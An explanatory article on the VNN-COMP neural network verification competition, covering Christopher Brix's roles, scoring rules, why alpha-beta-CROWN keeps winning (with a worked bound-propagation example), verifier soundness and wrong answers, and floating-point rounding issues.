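# What Christopher Brix's VNN-COMP reports show about the state of neural network verification

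## What does the competition test, and what was Christopher Brix's part in it?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves as intended. It began in 2020, and the seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Each network is already trained and turns input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. A verifier tries to settle one precise question about the network without changing it.

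A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too slight for a person to notice; the altered image is called an adversarial example. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) argue in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that, because of this weakness, deep learning needs mathematically rigorous analysis before it is used where safety is at stake. The yearly reports from 2022 onwards give a similar reason: neural networks largely lack the formal guarantees that safety-critical applications, such as autonomous systems and robotics, need for certification.

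### The verification problem

The competition's unit of work is the instance. It consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs, a property P that the outputs should have, and a time limit. The verifier has to show that

f(x) satisfies P for every x in X,

or else produce a counterexample, meaning one particular x in X for which f(x) breaks P. Competition files put the question the other way round, by describing what a counterexample would look like. A verifier that finds one therefore answers SAT, short for "satisfiable", and a verifier that has proved there is none answers UNSAT. In plainer words, the property is falsified or verified.

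A particularly common property is local robustness. For a photograph x that a classifier correctly assigns to class t, and a small number ε, X is the set of all images x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, that is, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. P requires that class t still gets the highest score. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark (a set of related instances) that tests this property on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. For some of its networks ε is 2/255, so each colour value can move up or down by up to two of the brightness steps used in an ordinary image file.

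There are too many altered images to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each could change only by a whole step from −2 to +2, there would already be 5³⁰⁷² variants, roughly 10²¹⁴⁷, and the set X also contains everything between the steps. A billion tests without a failure would cover almost none of it. Attacks do much better than random tests because they follow the network's gradients towards inputs that it gets wrong. But as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not imply that the property holds. The attack may have missed a counterexample. A verifier has to reason about all of X at once, typically by calculating bounds on the outputs that hold for every input in the set.

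Such a proof also covers only one photograph and its close neighbours, so the next photograph needs a new proof. Some benchmarks test properties over a wider range of inputs. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions, based on five numbers about the aircraft's situation. One of its properties requires that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, neither "strong left" nor "strong right" ranks as the worst option. Here X is a whole region of flight situations, and the property resembles a rule an engineer might write.

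A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when a counterexample exists, and complete if it would settle every instance given unlimited time. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that always gives up is sound, and one that always answers "verified" leaves no instance unanswered.

Two of the simpler entries in 2026 show what it means for a verifier to be incomplete or unsound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, runs an attack, then one kind of bounds calculation, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It is therefore incomplete, and it settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, while three other entrants settled all 186. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and returns "verified" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound".

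### How an edition runs

In 2020 the teams ran their own programs on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so the running times were not meaningfully comparable, and there was no winner. The organisers have since standardised nearly everything. Networks come in the ONNX file format and properties in the VNN-LIB format, so that every verifier receives the same problem. The organisers run all entries on rented Amazon cloud machines of about equal cost. Each team chooses a machine with many processors or one with a graphics processor (GPU), depending on its method.

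Each year, registration opens around February, participants discuss the rules in spring, benchmark proposals arrive between April and June, and teams submit their verifiers in July, shortly before the results. Proposers set the time limit for each instance in their benchmark, and the limits should total no more than six hours. ACAS Xu, for example, allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 instances. The six-hour limit does not seem strict, since two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track had budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours. Teams may tune their verifiers to a benchmark in advance, but proposers supply a script that generates new instances for the final run so that teams can't tune to the exact ones.

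The participating teams also vote on which benchmarks are scored. Since 2024 there have been two scored tracks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote but falls short of half. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 benchmarks in the regular track in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. The regular track's threshold keeps out benchmarks that hardly any program can read, but it presumably also favours the kinds of network that existing verifiers already handle, which matters when interpreting the scores.

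### Scoring

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points. Running out of time, crashing or answering "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. If errors are always detected, a verifier that is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

The 2022 competition still used a penalty of 100 points and gave a bonus to the fastest verifiers (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). The 2023 competition raised the penalty to 150 points and dropped the bonus (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

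Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In 2021, a majority vote among the verifiers settled disputes. Since 2022, verifiers have had to submit any counterexample they report, and the organisers check it by running the network on it.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (own points) ÷ (most points any verifier earned).

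On the 2026 benchmark cifar100, which has 200 instances, the verifier NeuralSAT proved 104 properties and found 33 counterexamples, for 1,370 points. The best entrant, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 and also found 33 counterexamples, for 1,600 points. A verifier's score is its points as a percentage of the best entrant's, so NeuralSAT scored 85.6 and α,β-CROWN scored 100, even though α,β-CROWN left 40 instances unsettled.

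The penalty for wrong answers can greatly lower a verifier's score. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT and another verifier, nnenum, each solved 183 instances correctly, but nnenum also gave one wrong answer, which lowered its score from 98.4 to 90.3. On a benchmark about distorted handwritten digits, the verifier ACT gave 65 right answers and 7 wrong ones, for a total of −400 points, which the organisers count as a score of zero.

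The overall score is the sum of a verifier's scores on all benchmarks, which have equal weight. In the 2026 regular track, the smallest benchmark had 12 instances and the largest had 1,080, so one answer on the smallest could count about 90 times as much as one on the largest. A verifier that can't read a benchmark scores zero on it. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the ranking towards verifiers that support every benchmark. They consider it a useful incentive but worry that it discourages new teams.

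### Brix as author, organiser and contestant

The staff directory of RWTH Aachen, a technical university in Germany, lists Christopher Brix at its chair for software modelling and verification. Brix came to the competition as a contestant. Brix and Thomas Noll, also of Aachen, had built a verifier and described it in *Debona* (2020). Its main idea was to calculate the upper and lower limits for each neuron independently, which takes longer but gives tighter limits. On one convolutional network (a type common in image recognition), Debona took about twice as long as the older verifier Neurify and proved robustness for 192 more inputs. Debona came sixth of twelve in the 2021 competition and eighth of eleven in 2022, when it attempted only five of the twelve benchmarks.

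By 2022 Brix was also one of the competition's five organisers, according to that year's VNN-COMP page, which links to an automated evaluation system on Brix's website. The year before, the organisers had installed every entry by hand and exchanged messages with the teams until it worked. With the new system, a team submitted the address of its code through a web page. The system then rented a fresh cloud machine, installed the verifier, ran it on the selected benchmarks, showed the output live and shut the machine down. Teams could repeat this for free as often as they liked, on the same machines as in the final run. Brix and colleagues say the automation made room for more benchmarks, and it may have helped the competition as much as any change to the rules. The 2025 VNN-COMP page still names Brix as the provider of the system, and lists Brix as one of four evaluation chairs.

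Stanley Bak, Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson wrote the 2021 report without Brix. His account of the first two editions is in the later overview.

| Edition | Report | Brix's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Müller and colleagues | second of five, with equal credit to the first |
| 2020–2022 (overview) | Brix and colleagues | first of five |
| 2023 | Brix and colleagues | first of four |
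| 2024 | Brix and colleagues | first of four |
| 2025 | Kaulen and colleagues | fourth of eleven |
| 2026 | Ladner and colleagues | not an author |

The 2026 announcement on the VNN-COMP website again listed Brix as an evaluation chair. But according to the report on that edition, Volkan Şahin developed and maintained the evaluation system, whose code the organisers have now published.

### Organisers who compete

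Brix refereed the competition and also contributed to α,β-CROWN, one of the competing tools. In 2023 Brix was on the α,β-CROWN team, which won, and was first author of the report announcing the result. In 2024 the team thanked Brix for development work, though Brix had not worked directly on its competition entries. Brix is also a co-author of BICCOS, a technique that α,β-CROWN has used since 2024 to tighten its calculations with information from subproblems it has already solved.

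Organisers of the competition often enter their own verifiers, because the field is small and most people able to run such a contest also build verifiers. The 2022 report's two lead authors both entered verifiers that year, and Mark Müller's came second. Bak has entered nnenum since the first edition and in 2026 added Vibecheck, which finished second. By a count of the team lists in Ladner and colleagues, six of the 2026 report's nine authors belonged to teams that between them entered seven of the thirteen verifiers. Organisers also propose benchmarks.

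As a safeguard, the organisers run every entry themselves, using scripts that the teams submit, so no team reports its own results. The rules and benchmarks are open to public discussion. The benchmarks, the raw results and, at least for 2026, the scoring scripts are public, so an outsider can recalculate the ranking. In 2022 the organisers also asked readers to help audit the results.

These measures protect the results better than they protect the choice of rules, which the contestants and organisers make together. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues considered two ways of scoring, and the choice determined which of Johnson's NNV and Bak's nnenum came fifth and which came sixth. Johnson and Bak both co-wrote that year's report, which discloses both outcomes. First place looks much less open to this kind of doubt, because α,β-CROWN had already won in 2021 and 2022, when Brix was entering a rival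 verifier.

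## Why does the same kind of verifier win every year?

α,β-CROWN has won all six ranked editions of VNN-COMP, from 2021 to 2026. It combines two techniques. Bound propagation calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs, layer by layer. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, and it keeps splitting until nothing is left undecided. In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues wrote that the best verifiers seemed to be converging on this combination, run on GPUs. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues came to the same conclusion in the following two years. A network with two neurons is enough to show how the method works.

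### A worked example

The network takes one number x between −1 and 1. Each of its two neurons applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The output is

s(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5),

and the property to prove is s(x) ≥ −0.6 for every allowed x.

In this example, a sketch of the graph is enough to check the property. The output is 0 up to x = −0.5, falls to −0.5 at x = 0 and then rises to 0.5, so the property holds by a small margin. But nobody can draw the graph of a network with 3,072 inputs, so a verifier has to work with bounds.

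The crudest bounds are intervals. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5, so the output can't be lower than 2·0 − 1.5 = −1.5. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the lowest value of one neuron, which occurs only when x ≤ 0, with the highest value of the other, which occurs only when x = 1.

Bound propagation of the CROWN type avoids some of this waste by replacing each ReLU with a straight line in x. For a lower bound on s, the neuron with the plus sign needs a line below its curve and the neuron with the minus sign needs a line above. Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(x), so 2·ReLU(x) ≥ 2αx. The best line above the other neuron joins the two ends of its curve, which gives ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Together,

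s(x) ≥ 2αx − 0.75(x + 1) = (2α − 0.75)x − 0.75.

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end of the range, where it equals −0.75 − |2α − 0.75|. With α = 0 the bound is −1.5, no better than the intervals, and with α = 1 it is −2. The best choice is α = 0.375, which cancels x and gives −0.75. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good one without risking a false proof.

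But −0.75 is still below −0.6, and no other slope does better. The upper line is too high at x = 0, where it puts the second neuron at 0.75 although its real value is 0.5. So the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where the first ReLU has its kink.

- For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0. The second neuron now has a shorter range and therefore a tighter line above it, 0.5(x + 1). The output is at least −0.5(x + 1), which is never below −0.5.
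- For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x. The second neuron's input is now always positive, so ReLU(x + 0.5) is exactly x + 0.5. The output is x − 0.5, which is again never below −0.5.

Both halves stay above −0.6, and that proves the property.

### From two neurons to large networks

The parts of α,β-CROWN correspond closely to these steps. CROWN is the original method of bounding with straight lines, and α-CROWN is the version that tunes their slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each slope in the direction that improves the bound. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lifts the bound from −1.5 to −1.3, and the program would keep raising α until the bound stopped improving. In a real network, it tunes the slopes of many neurons together.

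β-CROWN deals with a difficulty that the example hides. There, splitting on a neuron also split the range of x. In a deeper network, a condition such as "this neuron in layer five has a positive input" doesn't correspond to any simple range of inputs, so the verifier needs another way to use it. Take the left half of the example, and suppose that the program had the tighter line but could not restrict x to negative values. Over the full range, −0.5(x + 1) falls to −1, at x = 1. However, x ≤ 0 in this case, so for any β ≥ 0 the term βx is zero or negative, and adding it can only lower the expression:

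s(x) ≥ −0.5(x + 1) + βx.

With β = 0.5, the x cancels and the bound is −0.5, the same as before. β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to every split and tunes it along with the slopes. This keeps the split conditions inside the same fast calculation, however deep in the network they are.

Verifiers can also tighten the bounds by adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that relate several neurons. Raising a number by 0.5 can't raise its ReLU by more than 0.5, so ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ ReLU(x) + 0.5. Substituting this into the formula for s gives s(x) ≥ ReLU(x) − 0.5 ≥ −0.5, which proves the property without any split. The straight lines alone don't give this bound because each describes only one neuron.

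A good cutting plane can save many splits, but it must first be found. GCP-CROWN made it possible to use these inequalities within bound propagation, and relied on a separate optimisation program to supply them. BICCOS, which Brix helped develop, extracts them from cases that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the verifier has ruled out counterexamples in which neuron 4 is on (its input is positive) and neurons 9 and 12 are off. If the proof still works without the condition on neuron 12, then no counterexample can have neuron 4 on and neuron 9 off, and the verifier can use this fact in all the remaining cases.

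The team has kept adding to the method. GenBaB extends the splitting to curved functions, which have no kink to split at. Clip-and-Verify, new in 2025, discards the parts of a case that the existing bounds already rule out. The team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that it can cut running time by more than half on proofs that a neural controller is stable. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a conventional solver.

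Splitting also makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Every ReLU is either on or off, and once all of them are fixed, the network is a linear function that is easy to minimise. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is therefore practical only if the bounds are good enough to rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

A GPU can bound thousands of cases at once, because calculating linear bounds consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and all the cases need the same multiplications with different numbers. Older verifiers tended to pass each case to a linear-programming solver, which finds the exact minimum under a set of linear constraints but runs on an ordinary processor and takes much longer per case. The CROWN family's bounds are somewhat looser, but it can get through far more cases.

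### The rankings

α,β-CROWN's closest rival has changed every year. VeriNet came second in 2021, MN-BaB in 2022 and Marabou in 2023. The table gives the scores for the regular track since then.

| Edition | Possible points | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,200 | α,β-CROWN, 1,200.0 | PyRAT, 1,000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 |
| 2025 | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 |
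| 2026 | 2,400 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |

The lower places in the 2024 ranking are less certain, because NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in an unexpected file format, and NeuralSAT came last with a score of zero. Brix and colleagues give recalculated results in an appendix. First place is not in doubt, since α,β-CROWN had the top score on all twelve benchmarks.

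The runner-up earned 83% of the winner's score in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. Over the same period, the other teams moved to GPUs. In 2024, the verifiers in second to fifth place all ran without GPUs. In 2026, the top eight all used them, including PyRAT, which had run on a CPU in 2025. The teams also changed much else, so these results don't isolate the effect of the hardware, but they fit the explanation above.

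Some rivals have also adopted the winner's methods. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, implements the published α-CROWN and β-CROWN techniques and came seventh in 2026. NeuralSAT and PyRAT differ from the winner in important ways, but both still combine bounds with splitting. NeuralSAT organises its search like a solver for logical formulas, and PyRAT tracks the possible values of the neurons as zonotopes, geometric shapes that preserve some of the dependencies between neurons.

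### A runner-up written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck, the verifier that came within 3% of the winner in 2026, was new that year. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the software from a person's instructions in ordinary language. In the regular track, it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 instances and gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

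Most of the techniques in Vibecheck were already in the literature. Its description in Ladner and colleagues lists bound propagation, zonotopes, an exact solver and slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN, along with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that the team calls "maybe new". Bak also knows the field and its benchmarks as well as almost anyone. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI model can invent a better way to verify networks, but much stronger evidence that an expert with such a model can now build a competitive verifier very quickly. Until recently, a team needed years of programming to get near the top, which probably explains part of α,β-CROWN's lead. If teams no longer need those years, others should be able to catch up in the same way.

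### How much does the dominance mean?

α,β-CROWN's lead in the 2026 regular track did not come from the seven benchmarks, out of 24, that its own team proposed. In the scores reported by Ladner and colleagues, it ranked first, alone or tied, on all 17 benchmarks from other proposers, for a perfect 1,700 points to Vibecheck's 1,632.5. On the team's own seven, Vibecheck was narrowly ahead, with 646.1 points to 643.9. Another verifier beat α,β-CROWN on only three benchmarks, all proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. ACT reported more proofs on one, Vibecheck found one more counterexample on another, and α,β-CROWN lost the third because of a single wrong answer.

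The team's proposals therefore don't explain its victory, though they did widen its lead over some of the others. PyRAT finished 530 points behind, about half of them from those seven benchmarks. On one, which concerns the stability of a small drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances and no other tool settled more than nine.

More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck comes from one benchmark on traffic-sign recognition, for which no verifier proved any property. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, a difference worth 38.9 of the 65.4 points between them. The gap between the two best verifiers was therefore largely due to how well they attack networks.

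Many of the older benchmarks no longer separate the leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on 13 of the 24. Nine verifiers got the maximum score on a benchmark about an aircraft-taxiing controller, and seven did on one whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle correctly, 190 were in five benchmarks, all with image classifiers.

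#### What a simple baseline can do

SuperSimple, the minimal verifier described earlier, gives a better idea of which instances are hard. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen wrote it as a baseline for the competition, and it ran without a GPU. It calculates bounds with the α,β-CROWN team's software library and tunes the slopes, but it never splits. In the worked example, it would reach a bound of −0.75 and return "unknown".

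SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances in 2026, or 46% of the regular track. More than half of these, 823, were in safeNLP, a benchmark with 1,080 instances on very small networks that classify sentences. SuperSimple also settled 149 of the 150 instances in a malware-detection benchmark, more than Vibecheck or PyRAT. Kaulen suggests that a benchmark is of little further use for measuring progress if such a simple program can almost finish it.

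SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On the benchmark cifar100, it found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. The comparison is a little unfair to this baseline, because it scored above zero on only 15 of the 24 benchmarks and the proposers of cifar100 had removed the instances that plain CROWN could verify. Even so, the elaborate verifiers' advantage seems to be mostly in proofs, as one would expect if they win because of splitting and tighter bounds.

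#### Tuning

Because teams may tune their verifiers to the benchmarks, the ranking reflects how well each verifier performs when its own developers configure it. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and recommends the main version for all other purposes. NNV's developers also choose their approach for each benchmark. Tuning can't explain every strong result, because NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, and its team says it needs no tuning. Still, an ordinary user who runs the verifiers on a new network may well get a different ranking.

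In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), Matthias König and colleagues compared verifiers on local robustness and found that no single one was best on every instance. The leading verifiers solved partly different instances, which is a reason to run several. Doing so would have helped less in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN left so few instances unsolved that its twelve rivals together could have added at most 209 correct answers, about 6% of the track. But those verifiers were tuned and most of the benchmarks were familiar, so the gain could be larger elsewhere.

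#### Progress from year to year

The scores also don't measure how fast the field is improving, because each is relative to the best verifier of its year and the set of benchmarks keeps changing. α,β-CROWN settled 2,285 regular instances in 2024, 2,575 in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the regular track doubled from 12 benchmarks to 24 over the same period. Kaulen and colleagues proposed reducing tuning and adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress. A year later, Ladner and colleagues still listed both as ideas for the future.

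A few old benchmarks offer a rough substitute. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every instance within the time limit of just under two minutes. Part of that improvement is due to faster hardware, but the competition doesn't measure how much.

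## Can an answer of "verified" be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier claims to have proved a property, it returns only a single word, which the organisers of VNN-COMP accept unless some entrant has produced a valid counterexample. A false proof that nobody refutes earns as many points as a real one. The competition can therefore expose wrong "verified" answers without being able to confirm that the rest are correct.

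### The wrong answers of 2026

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave wrong answers in the 2026 regular track, according to Ladner and colleagues' results. The other five, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, gave none.

| Verifier | Wrong answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware detection 2, ACAS Xu 1, controller safety 1 |
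| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures count both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or didn't work. A bad counterexample does much less harm than a false proof, because a user who tries it will notice. Most of Agate's errors seem to be of this less harmful kind. Its developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which is consistent with Agate getting no credit for any of them.

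Some of the other errors must have been rejected counterexamples, because the organisers can mark "verified" as wrong only if they have a valid counterexample. They had none for the instance where α,β-CROWN made its only error, which no verifier settled. ACT found 46 of the 47 known counterexamples on ACAS Xu. That leaves one instance where its "verified" could have been marked wrong, so at least two of its three errors there were rejected counterexamples.

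The published results don't show whether the remaining errors were false proofs. For example, all of NeuralSAT's errors on SoundnessBench were on instances that do have a counterexample, where either kind of error is possible. Excluding Agate, at most 177 of the errors can have been false proofs. The other twelve verifiers got credit for 12,948 "verified" answers, so the false proofs that the competition caught amount to at most about 1.4% of that number.

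That figure is only partly reassuring, because most of the errors were on networks where counterexamples are easy to find. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and two verifiers settled all 1,080 instances. The organisers recorded no errors on the larger image classifiers in cifar100 and tinyimagenet. This is some evidence of soundness, since on cifar100 NNV missed 21 of the 33 known counterexamples but never answered "verified" on those instances. However, a standard attack can find the known counterexamples in cifar100, and a false proof could go undetected where attacks fail.

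The penalties for wrong answers were large enough to change the ranking. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers, but the penalties for its 86 errors reduced its total to −3,270. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark instead of zero and narrowly passed PyRAT for third place overall.

### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch bugs in verifiers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the first, SAT ReLU, from 100 random logical formulas, of which 50 can be satisfied and 50 can't. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and it can be satisfied if some choice of true and false values meets all of them. Manino translated each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

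For example, such a translation can represent true as 1 and false as 0. ReLU(c − a − b) is then 1 when the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds. Subtracting one such term per condition from 1 gives an output y₁ that reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output, y₂, to exclude those values. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. y₂ is the sum of this expression over all the variables, so requiring y₂ ≤ 0 restricts every input to 0 or 1.

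In 2026 four verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all on satisfiable formulas, possibly because its attack stopped at values close to 0 and 1 rather than exactly 0 and 1.

A perfect result on SAT ReLU is less impressive than it looks, because eight verifiers found all 50 counterexamples. Most verifiers try an attack before a proof. If the attack succeeds, the code that calculates bounds doesn't run, so any bugs in it don't show up.

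In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore hid the counterexamples. They trained networks to give wrong answers on inputs they had chosen in advance and correct, robust answers on most others, so that attacks would have little to guide them to the planted inputs. When its attack fails, a verifier has to go on to its proof stage, and if it then answers "verified", the researchers know that the answer is wrong. Using 206 hidden counterexamples, they found bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the researchers also develop α,β-CROWN.

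The competition now uses SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that all of its instances in 2025 had a counterexample, so a team that knew this could have set its verifier never to answer "verified". The 2026 version prevented this by including properties that hold.

| Verifier | Verified (14 hold) | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
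| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's standard attack found nothing, which suggests that the counterexamples were well hidden. CORA found none either, but it proved all 14 true properties and no false ones. This is better evidence of soundness than a high score on an ordinary benchmark. The results of the top two tools are harder to interpret because they found most of the counterexamples, which left fewer instances to test whether they would give false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, and knowing how the counterexamples were hidden may have helped it find them.

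### Answers that nobody can contradict

SobolBox, whose developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound, scored 100 on two benchmarks in 2026, one for the aircraft-taxiing controller and the other for a special class of networks with two inputs. Across the regular track, it received credit for 204 "verified" answers and made two errors. Nearly all of those answers were on networks with five inputs or fewer, where a search of the outputs can be fairly thorough.

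SobolBox's answers were correct about 99% of the time, well above the 93.75% needed for answering to raise a verifier's expected score. But a high success rate on these benchmarks doesn't prove that any given answer is correct, and two errors on the image-generator benchmark reduced SobolBox's score there to zero. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition gives the same 10 points for any "verified" answer that isn't shown to be wrong, however the verifier reached it.

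Nobody found a valid counterexample for any of the 484 instances in four of the 24 regular benchmarks. A program that answered "verified" to everything would have scored 100 on each of those four. It would have lost heavily on most of the others, but a negative benchmark total counts as zero. Based on the published results, it would have ended with roughly 480 points, more than SobolBox.

On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier related to the networks in language models, ACT answered "verified" on all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. No other tool contradicted ACT, so it got the top score and lowered α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5, although the overall ranking would have been the same without it.

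ACT's results give reasons for doubt. It was much weaker on ordinary image classifiers. On cifar100, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the distorted-digits benchmark, it answered every instance and was wrong on seven of the eight that have a counterexample. If those seven errors were false proofs, ACT answered "verified" on that benchmark almost regardless of whether the property held.

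But all 200 properties may well be true. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and ACT has a built-in check that compares its calculated bounds with runs of the network. The proposers warn that, because of this filtering, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The 2026 report doesn't establish whether ACT found a better method or has a bug. A counterexample to one of ACT's answers would prove that it has a bug, but failing to find one would leave the question open.

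### Rounding errors

The result of checking a counterexample can also depend on the machine. While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, as Wu (2025) told participants in the message *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szasz (2025) gives an example with 64-bit numbers, which can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and round it to 2⁵³. As a result,

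(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ + 2.

A CPU and a GPU may add the same numbers in different orders and get different results. The difference is usually tiny, but it matters when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property.

Earlier editions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. But this can penalize a verifier for a correct answer. For example, the lowest output of the two-neuron network from the previous section is exactly −0.5, at x = 0, so the property s(x) ≥ −0.5 is true. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, x = 0 still passes as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly proved the property loses 150 points.

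In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues calculated the results with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples. The tolerance raised SobolBox's errors from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20, presumably because more counterexamples became valid and contradicted more "verified" answers. Some of the extra errors may therefore have been correct answers to the original question.

The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs. The organisers now run every reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software, on a processor, and there are three possible outcomes:

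- If the input and the resulting output meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any verifier that answered "verified" loses points.
- If the input meets them exactly but the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that reported it gets full points, but nobody else loses any.
- Otherwise, the organisers count it as a wrong answer.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both still earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer invalidate a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The rule makes verdicts reproducible, though an input very close to the boundary might still get a different verdict on other software.

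Rounding also affects proofs in two ways. Most verification methods treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the network in use rounds at every step. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so a bound that should be slightly below a threshold can come out slightly above it.

Szasz reports that no existing verifier is sound once floating-point arithmetic is taken into account. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they claimed it only for calculations on a CPU, and their entry that year used a GPU. Even careful rounding in the verifier may not be enough, because the machine running the network may add numbers in a different order. In the example above, a verifier using the second order concludes that the result is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, but a machine using the first order gets 2⁵³.

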